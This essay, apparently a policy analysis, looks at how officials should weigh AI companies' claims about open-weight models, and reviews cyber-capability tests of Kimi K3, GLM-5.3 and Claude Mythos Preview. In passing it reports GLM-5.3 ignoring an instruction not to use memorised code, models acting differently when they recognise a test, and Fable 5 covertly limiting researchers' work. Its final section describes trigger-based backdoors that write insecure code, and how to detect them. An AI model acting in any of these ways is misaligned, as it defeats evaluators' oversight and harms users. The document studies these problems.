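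Exact figures are then useless, because the expert would add 10 to the true value, the listener would learn to subtract 10, the expert would add more, and so on. But the expert can still credibly say "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30, and the listener responds at the midpoints, 15 and 65. At a true danger of 30, the expert wants a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so the expert has no reason to lie when the danger is above or below 30. If the expert wants a response that is too strong by 25 points or more, the listener can learn nothing from any message.

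The model assumes a single conversation and a listener who knows how biased the expert is, and neither assumption holds in Washington. But it suggests that officials can learn something from a company whose interests are close to the public's, and that they should trust its rough judgements more than its precise figures.

A speaker reveals much more if the listener can check the speaker's statements. The speaker can then withhold results but can't lie about them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. Suppose developers hold safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If officials treat a silent developer as average, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones now average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and this continues until only the worst have a reason to stay silent. Officials can therefore treat silence as bad news. The argument fails if officials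 don't know whether the developer ran the test, or if the developer has an innocent reason for secrecy, such as not wanting to publish a method of attack.

A speaker can also gain credibility by doing something that would not be worthwhile if the claim were false. Michael Spence developed this idea, known as a costly signal, in 1973, using education as his example. A developer that holds back its own model as too dangerous gives up sales, which is some evidence that it believes the claim. The evidence is weaker if the developer lacked the chips to serve the model anyway, or if the announcement impressed investors.

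A warning that harms the firm issuing it is evidence of sincerity only if the firm expected the harm. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics told the Financial Times that the company's own warnings had helped bring about the ban. If they were right, the warnings hurt Anthropic, but the company may not have seen the ban coming, so the harm is weak evidence of its sincerity.

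Courts have long given special treatment to statements against interest. The US Federal Rules of Evidence generally exclude hearsay (statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert), but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's financial or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This test protects against lies better than against honest mistakes. A concession is also weaker evidence if everyone already knew the fact, or if the speaker gave up a small point to seem trustworthy on a larger one.

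### Who gains from which rule

To apply these standards, a regulator needs to know what each speaker wants. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) reported that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that all the model developers among them already published weights. The first claim is slightly overstated, since Microsoft, a signatory, resells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service. Still, commercial interest can explain much of the list.

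Nvidia's interest in open models is less obvious, because closed developers buy its chips too. But Google and Amazon also design their own chips for their data centres. Companies that run open models on their own machines or with smaller cloud providers don't have that alternative, so wider use of open models brings Nvidia customers who depend on it. Huang said early in 2026 that open models already produced a quarter of all tokens, the fragments of text that language models generate.

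Governments have stakes as well. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports that the US government lets Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge. The government therefore collects money from a trade that Amodei wants it to stop. This would be a weak motive if the quantities are trivial, as a Commerce Department official said. Some officials were also in open conflict with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said no AI company was more hostile to the American soldier.

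| Party | What it could gain if open weights stay unrestricted | What it could gain from restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud sellers | More customers who run their own models | Little, except where they also resell closed models |
| Closed-model developers | Little, unless they release open models too | Fewer cheap rivals |
| American open-model developers | Freedom to release | Fewer Chinese rivals, if a ban covers only Chinese models |
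| Start-ups that build on models | Lower costs and a choice of supplier | Little, unless they sell testing or security |
| US government | Wider use of AI, more research | More control, protection for American firms |
| Chinese government | Influence through widely used Chinese models | Little |
| Advocacy groups | Donations from supporters of openness or from industry | Donations from people alarmed by AI |

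Some parties did not lean the way the table predicts. A ban limited to Chinese models would remove competitors of Reflection and Arcee AI, two American open-model developers, yet both signed the letter. The letter does not mention China, which makes their signatures weaker evidence. They may have feared that a ban on Chinese models would be extended to their own.

Advocacy groups can have a financial stake in their claims about AI risk, though they often look disinterested because they sell nothing. A group that raises money by warning of catastrophe would find it hard to say that the danger had passed. Funding from technology companies would make it hard for a group to say that the danger was real. Officials should ask such groups who funds them, as they would ask a company what it sells.

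### What the open letter claims

Most of what Nvidia and its co-signatories wrote in their letter is what companies in their position would write whether or not it was true. They claimed that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, help customers avoid being locked in to one supplier, and create rivalry among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. The letter by itself should hardly change a regulator's mind on these points.

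Amodei runs a closed-model company, so his agreement with the signatories on access and competition should count for more. He also accepted that open weights give customers more control. When speakers with opposite interests agree about a fact, neither side's bias easily explains the agreement. Amodei and the signatories still disagree about the size of the effect on competition, and settling that requires market data.

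The signatories also argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. CrowdStrike, one of the original signatories, sells protection against cyberattacks. The claim may well be right, but evidence for it would have to come from how attackers and defenders use such models.

Another passage says that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Companies that publish open models were criticizing other companies' products when they made this claim, but OpenAI and Google later signed too, even though the claim went against their own commercial interests.

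OpenAI's and Google's signatures on the letter are weak evidence. Mike Masnick pointed out in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that coverage had quickly focused on the absence of the leading closed developers, so the two companies may have signed to end the bad publicity. A signature on a three-page letter also doesn't show which sentences the signatory believes. A detailed account by OpenAI of how one of its own models had failed would be much better evidence.

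The letter's main concession, that developers lose control of weights once they release them, runs against the signatories' interest. But officials learn almost nothing from it, because everyone who understands the technology already knew it. The concession is useful in practice because the signatories cannot easily deny it later. They added that prohibition is the wrong response to this risk. That is a policy judgement, and the honesty of the concession does not make it more likely to be right.

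The signatories defended distillation, a widely used technique, and said targeted legal and commercial frameworks should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models. Amodei endorsed those frameworks in nearly the same words. This agreement is less informative than the one about access because neither side said which kinds of distillation are unlawful. OpenAI could therefore warn against distillation and still sign.

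The letter's signatories also ask the government to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers. Some of the money spent on this would presumably go to Nvidia and to another signatory, Dell, which sells servers.

### Anthropic's statement and its critics

In a statement that Anthropic published, Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American AI companies and would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

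Both points weaken the case for a ban that could have made his company money. But he wasn't asking for the ban, and critics had accused him of wanting it, so the concessions also helped his defence. The point about attackers does not depend on his word, but the point about competition is somewhat more credible coming from him, because he knows the market and the admission gave his critics something to quote.

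Amodei made another concession that attracted less attention. He wrote that distillation cannot give China equal or superior models and can only bring the country to within a few months of the American frontier. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them for military superiority or repression, so by his own account distillation alone would not produce that outcome. However, he also argues that distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow, and so partly defeats the chip controls.

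His three proposals serve Anthropic to different degrees:

- **Keeping powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China.** This would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would bear much of the cost.
- **Cracking down on industrial-scale distillation.** This would protect what Anthropic sells. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which, as The Next Web noted, makes Anthropic the one company in the argument with a direct commercial injury.
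- **Mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.** These would cost Anthropic something, since they would cover its own Claude models. Amodei acknowledged that they would have to be global to work, and would need Beijing's agreement.

Masnick concedes that the chip controls, whatever their faults, do not target a business model. He objects mainly to the distillation proposal. He argues that tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. That would be persuasive if every model were tested, but until Beijing agrees to testing, making distillation harder might limit what an untested Chinese model can do. Restricting distillation is also relevant to Amodei's worry about state power, which tests for misuse do not address. Masnick is right that the proposal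 with the clearest benefit to Anthropic is the least connected to misuse, and officials should ask for separate evidence that distillation transfers dangerous abilities.

He also warns that mandatory testing can become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. The American Conservative's opinion article *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* goes further, calling Anthropic's motives self-serving and arguing that stopping competitors from learning from its models could turn a modest, temporary lead into a lasting one. This is a reasonable prediction about the proposal's effect, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely feared Chinese models would make the same proposal.

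In August, after Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, Amodei responded in a post that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He said that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models.

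This answer is better evidence than a statement about his intentions because anyone can check it against the texts of the bills. It addresses the worry about start-ups fairly well, but not the worry about a competitor like Moonshot, whose open model is close to the frontier and would probably fall under the rules.

Anthropic's record on state legislation offers a further check on its claims. In Massachusetts it endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and allowed the attorney general to sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions, according to Axios. The stricter bill would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so endorsing it is a costly signal of a kind. The signal would be stronger if the rules cost Anthropic more than its rivals, but a company that already tests heavily might find them cheaper to follow.

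### How sponsorship affects research

Medicine offers the best measurements of how interests affect evidence, because researchers can compare many company-funded studies with many others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers about studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second.

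If 60% of independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of sponsored studies did. That is a real bias, but sponsored studies would still reach conclusions unfavourable to the sponsor fairly often, so they remain informative. Part of the gap might also exist because companies pay to test products they expect to succeed.

Lundh and colleagues found the sponsored studies no worse on most standard checks, and better at blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who receives which treatment), so careless methods do not explain the difference. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, pointed to two other explanations, comparing the product with an unsuitable alternative and leaving some results unpublished. An official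 who checks only whether a company ran its test competently would miss all of these problems. The official also needs to ask what the company compared its model with and what else it tested.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that more recent trials also tended to favour their sponsors, with favourable results in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. But industry funding does not always go with larger reported benefits. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, showed larger benefits when industry had not sponsored them. The industry-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (95% against 75%), though that difference could be due to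 chance.

One possible explanation is that a company uses animal studies to decide which drugs to take into expensive human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it money. If so, research a company does to guide its own decisions may be more reliable than research it does to persuade others. This would favour asking AI developers for the internal test reports their managers used in deciding to release a model.

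Evidence that companies submit to regulators looks worse. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined key comments on the US Food and Drug Administration's 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes. On flavours, opponents of regulation relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review and had conflicts of interest. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, examined 74 pieces of evidence that four tobacco companies cited against plain packaging in Britain. They judged the quality poor and found no independent, peer-reviewed source that supported the companies' case.

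Tobacco companies had an unusually bad record, so these results may not carry over to AI. A poorly sourced claim can still be true, but the listener has to rely more on the speaker's word, which is when the speaker's commercial interest matters most.

### Public comments on American AI policy

Some direct evidence about AI now comes from the written comments that anyone can send when a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the comments on 40 such proposals and requests from ten agencies. The study began with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing attachments shorter than two pages, mass campaigns and other unsuitable files. A language model then extracted the citations. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations in a sample that people had annotated by hand, depending on how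 the commenter had cited the source.

Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies are not overwhelming regulators with technical literature through public comments, but note that companies can also lobby, testify to Congress and speak to the press.

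The gap partly reflects a division of labour between companies and trade associations. The associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate and government documents at more than twice, but they did not cite significantly more research. Counting only the companies' comments therefore understates how much legal and official material industry gives an agency.

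The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. About half of the business comments contained a self-citation, but this share did not differ reliably from that of other groups once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities, produced 55% of all self-citations.

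The paper says at one point that businesses most often refer to their own research, but its own figures contradict this. Of the research articles that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. However, nearly two thirds of businesses' self-citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 self-citations, and the researchers present it as a pattern for further study.

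The study has important limits. The researchers did not examine why commenters cited a source, what the cited websites contained, or whether any of it influenced an agency. They could detect self-citations more easily in research articles than on websites, so they may have missed many cases of companies citing their own blogs. They also call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, but they did not record which policies the commenters supported, and a group can cite many kinds of source that all support the same position.

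A business with a low citation count may still have something to contribute, such as knowledge of its own products that no outsider has published.

### What firms know and what outsiders can check

The main objection to discounting companies' claims is that nobody knows a model better than the company that built it. A developer has its training records, its customers' logs and the results of tests it never published. The House committees' warning about Zhipu's model came partly from an American developer. Officials who ignored such reports would often learn of a danger late.

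In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert who knows the danger exactly still cannot convey it if the expert's interest is too far from the listener's. Checking helps, even if officials check only some claims. The firm in the first row of the table raises the alarm with probability 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.80 if it is not. Suppose the prospect of an inspection, with a penalty for false reports, cuts the second figure to 0.10. The same warning would then raise belief in the danger from 10% to 51%, rather than to 12%, even in a case that nobody inspects.

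Claims about a model are much easier to check once its developer has released the weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then repeat a test of it. Outsiders can repeat a test of a closed model only with the developer's cooperation, or at least its tolerance, though they can still discover some things without help. According to The American Conservative, AI researchers found that Anthropic's Fable 5 was covertly limiting their work, and the company then made the limits visible.

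Someone with access to Anthropic's records could also check the accusation that Moonshot distilled Fable. Techdirt reported that several unnamed people did not see how Moonshot could have done it in the short time Fable 5 had been available. Dated logs of the suspicious queries would help resolve this. According to Tom's Hardware, Bessent said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. Independent experts could test that claim if the government released the evidence.

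Forecasts are harder to verify, and companies often have no special knowledge of the subject. Amodei worries that capable models could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He says rigorous testing before release should answer such questions. Testing can show whether a model gives useful instructions, but not how fast a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which a public health agency knows more about than Anthropic does. Similarly, Nvidia knows a great deal about who buys its chips but has no obvious advantage in predicting what criminals will do with open models.

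A developer's word may not be enough to settle a safety dispute, even about its own model. In the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability in an Anthropic model, and the company disputed how serious it was. The export controls that followed took Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic knew the model best, but it also had the most to lose from agreeing that the flaw was serious. Testers with no stake in the outcome could have reproduced the flaw and measured what it let an attacker do, but estimating how many attackers would have used it would still have required judgement.

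## What a capability test shows and what it leaves open

Testing a model lets officials rely less on what companies tell them about it. But a test produces only a score, and officials need to know how likely the model is to cause harm. They have to infer from the score that the model has an ability, then that someone will use the ability outside the test, and then that this use will cause harm.

Each step lowers the probability. Suppose a test makes officials 90% sure that a model can break into small company networks. They think that if it can, there is a 40% chance that criminals will use it for this, and that if criminals do, there is a 25% chance of serious damage. The probability of serious damage, p in the error-cost formula, is then 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 9%. A test that made officials certain of the ability would raise p only to 10%, while one that left them 10% sure would lower it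 to 1%.

### What can go wrong between a score and a harm

A model may score well because its training data contained the answers, which researchers call contamination. This is hard to avoid in tests built from public code, since developers train their models on such code. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, asked GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that worried the House committees, to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs it only supported a finding the model had already reached, so fewer than 80% of the successes depended on it. Cutting off internet access would not have stopped the model from using this code, because it had learned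 the code in training.

Private tests reduce the risk that a model has already seen the test material in training. Zhipu (Z.ai) claimed that its previous model, GLM-5.2, was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated programming benchmark. The disagreement may be due to contamination of the public benchmarks, but it may also be due to the different kind of task in CAISI's benchmark.

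Some tasks fail to measure what their designers intended. UK AISI built a simulated network named Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and did not complete the test. The failure is therefore little evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems. Scoring can also be too generous. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A tester who checked only the answers would have counted these runs as successes.

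Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. The number of tokens a model may use also affects its score. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Britain's AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and expects that recent models would improve further with more. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which Bengio and colleagues reported was becoming more common.

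Even a genuine ability may not carry over from a test to real targets. Testers usually tell the model what to attack and give it a way into the network. Criminals have to find their own way in and obtain enough computing power to run a large model, and they may prefer the tools they already have. The damage also depends on how well the victim detects the attack and recovers from it.

Evidence about these later steps comes mostly from investigations of real attacks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These reports are evidence that criminals use open models, but they do not show whether the attacker would have failed without one.

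### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model takes over a test network even once without cheating, this shows that it can take over that network, but not how often it would succeed. A failure shows only that the model did not manage the attack in those attempts, with those tools and that budget.

Suppose a model succeeds at a type of attack 2% of the time. The probability that it fails 41 times in a row is 0.98^41, or about 44%, so a tester could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. An attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

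Failures become more informative as testers try harder. If skilled people have given a model good tools, a large budget and extra training on the task, and it still fails hundreds of times, it probably cannot do the task. The difference between failures and successes also affects how officials should treat tests by interested parties. A developer can make its own model look harmless by testing it badly, but a company that wants a competitor's open model to look dangerous has to produce a success, which other people can then try to reproduce.

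### Matching the claim to the test

Companies often test a narrow skill and then claim a broad one. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford University, propose a way to check such claims. An official should first decide whether the claim concerns a criterion, which testers can measure directly, or a construct, which is abstract. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. The official then states the claim exactly and asks whether the evidence supports it, looking at five kinds of validity:

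- **Content validity:** whether the tasks cover everything that the claim covers.
- **Criterion validity:** whether the scores agree with an established measure of the same thing.
- **Construct validity:** whether the test measures the intended ability or something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- **External validity:** whether the result would hold in other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** whether the testers have considered what happens when people interpret the scores and act on them.

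The brief applies these questions to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65%. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer specialist multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, because the test covers only three subjects and one format. They find that the score largely fails to support a claim about general reasoning. They describe these ratings as subjective, and another reader might find the second claim better supported than they do.

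The brief concentrates on companies that exaggerate what their models can do, but its method applies equally well to claims that a model is safe. "This model is not dangerous" is a broad claim about a construct, and a low score on one set of tasks supports it no better than a high GPQA score supports a claim about reasoning.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

ExploitBench, one of the two main tests that UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3, covers 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 engine. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and CAISI awards up to 16 flags for successive achievements. Kimi K3 captured 32% of the available flags, which does not mean that it took control of the target in 32% of the tasks. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

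The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete the attack by itself.

The table's ExploitBench average for the leading American models and its zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other results are the institutes'.

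| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. How testers phrase a request can affect such a finding. Earlier in July, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks that did not mention a malicious purpose. The report on Kimi K3 covers only the model's behavior during the attack tasks, so it does not show how the model would respond to someone who said they were planning a crime.

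The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They used few benchmarks, partly because the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited what they could run. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a path for the attacker.

The evaluators also tested the American closed models with system-level safeguards off, to measure their full ability. Customers use these models with the safeguards on and cannot remove them. The test therefore compares ability fairly but understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal compared with its American competitors. Training away Kimi K3's refusals would probably have changed its scores very little, since it was already attempting the tasks.

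To compare the overall cyber ability of American and Chinese models on a chart, CAISI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from the pattern of successes and failures. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has odds of 1 to 10 on a task (about 9%), a model 400 points ahead has even odds. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability across all the tasks. Most models' ratings are based on several kinds of cyber test, but Kimi K3's is based on ExploitBench alone, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. If Kimi K3 were unusually weak at browser exploits and better at other attacks, the chart would underrate it.

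Scores on the same benchmark can also shift between reports. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own report, but the model's score was 24% in the joint report two weeks later, with no explanation for the change. That difference is small next to the 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models, but it is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

### How much 41 tasks and ten runs can show

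A model that fails 41 times out of 41 does not necessarily have a success rate of zero. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The upper end for 0 of 41 is the rate r at which a run of 41 failures would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − r)^41 = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.086.

The exact interval therefore runs from 0 to about 9%. The leading models averaged 20 in 41, which gives an interval of about 33% to 65% if treated as a single model's result. The intervals are far apart, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference in building complete exploits.

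The network attack gives much weaker evidence. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, and the exact interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%, so it might complete the attack once in hundreds of attempts or nearly half the time. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that two equally reliable models would differ at least this much by chance, in either direction, given the total number of successes. For 1 of 10 against 6 of 10, that probability is 0.057, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. Against the model that succeeded seven times, it is about 0.02.

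That threshold is only a convention, and a result of 0.06 does not show that the models are equally good. The average number of steps also favours the American models, but the institutes did not report how much the ten runs varied, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for that average. Comparing Kimi K3 with whichever American models did best also exaggerates the difference somewhat. Kimi K3 is very probably less reliable at this attack than the best American models, but ten runs are too few to determine precisely how much less.

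All these intervals measure only chance variation within the test. They would apply to real targets only if the testers had drawn their tasks at random from the systems that criminals attack, which nobody did. ExploitBench uses known flaws in one part of one browser, Chrome, and gives the model the patch. Chrome is heavily protected, so a model that cannot fully exploit it might still break into an old file server. The network attack is easier than many real ones because nobody is defending the network. All ten runs also attacked the same network, so they are closer to one sample than ten as evidence about company networks in general.

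The choice of tasks can change the conclusion. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems at cyber tasks. Barry used a different set of tests and estimated the longer gap given in his title, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Opposite headlines from similar results

The Kimi K3 report supports both a reassuring headline and an alarming one. Its opening lines describe the model as significantly below the frontier, and press coverage by Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and The Decoder also led with this gap. Both could have reported just as accurately that a model anyone could soon download had taken over a simulated company network by itself.

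The officials also drew that conclusion, but near the end of their report, where they said that Kimi K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it access. Further down its article, The Decoder said the results would cause concern in the real world. It also reported UK AISI's warning that the gap between open and closed models was no reason for complacency.

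In April, UK AISI had used almost the same words about Mythos Preview, after it completed the same network attack in three of ten attempts. Computing's headline was *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Kimi K3's one success in ten is hard to distinguish statistically from three in ten (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.58). Mythos Preview was still the stronger model. It reached step 22 on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3, and CAISI later scored it at 57% on ExploitBench. But the headlines differed mainly because the press compared Mythos Preview with all earlier models and Kimi K3 with the best models of July.

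A regulator should use the gap between Kimi K3 and American models to judge whether China has caught up, and the attack Kimi K3 completed to judge whether criminals could use it against a badly protected clinic. That attack would be just as worrying if American models had failed the test.

Irregular separately tested Kimi K3 on machines it chose itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports results from three sets of tasks. The model did well on short technical problems. It was also the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. On FrontierCyber, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real software and devices, it made progress but did not complete any of the tasks.

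These results agree with the joint test on the main points. Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2, worse than the strongest closed models, and able to finish a long attack at least occasionally. The agreement is useful because Irregular used different tasks. However, Irregular did not say how many scenarios or runs Kimi K3 attempted, so a reader cannot tell whether the model solved one in five or one in fifty.

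Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this result with nine of ten scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but notes that the tests were not identical.

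### The outside check of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Mythos Preview sound powerful. In April 2026 it announced the model as the first that could build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in the Anthropic post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, repeat the claim and add that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

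UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. It solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the multi-step test "The Last Ones". It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

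These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, and they come from a body that does not sell the model. They are less direct evidence for the claim about exploits, because completing a network attack involves many other skills. CAISI's later ExploitBench results provide some more direct evidence. Mythos Preview scored 57%, against 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8.

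UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on networks without defenders and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute did not confirm that the model was too dangerous to release, so Anthropic's decision to limit access rested on a further judgement about who would use the model and against whom.

The British tests also showed how quickly a failure can go out of date. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37), but the model had not completed Cooling Tower before. An official who took the April failure on Cooling Tower as evidence that the model could not attack such networks would soon have been wrong, even though Anthropic had not announced a new model.

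By then the institute was running out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest individual tasks on every attempt, and each of those would take an expert at least eight hours. A perfect score shows that a model is at least good enough for the test, but not how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed.

Anthropic's September post made a different claim, that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. The post appears to be the developer's report that the House committees cited without naming the company. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). These percentages count only complete exploits, so they are not comparable with Kimi K3's 32%, which includes partial progress.

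If the attempts were all independent, the data would be compatible with anything from a lead of three percentage points for GLM-5.3 to a lead of six for Mythos Preview. But the benchmark has only 41 vulnerabilities, and the models must have tried many of them repeatedly, so the attempts were probably not independent, which would make the real uncertainty larger. GLM-5.3 is also the newer model, and its training data could have included more published material about these flaws. The two results can reasonably be called comparable, but they do not establish that the models are equally capable in general. Outsiders can check the GLM-5.3 result, which makes Anthropic's interest in the answer less of a problem.

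### Claims that tests are said to miss

The House committees found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) called this part of their report "a bit handwavy" and suggested that the finding probably applies to any AI system.

The committees' claim is hard to contradict because it says "can" and "may". A test that reveals a problem would be taken to show that the models are risky, while one that reveals nothing may have missed the problem. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and it could count against the claim only if the committees said which tests should find the problem.

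Researchers can investigate a more specific worry behind the claim. A developer could train a model to behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or the name of a government agency, and then write insecure code or leak data. Ordinary tests would probably miss this because they would not contain the trigger. Finding such a trigger would be evidence for the worry if others could reproduce its effect. To look for one, researchers could send a model pairs of coding requests that differ only in who is asking, and check whether one set of programs has more security flaws. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot quietly change the copies researchers have already downloaded.

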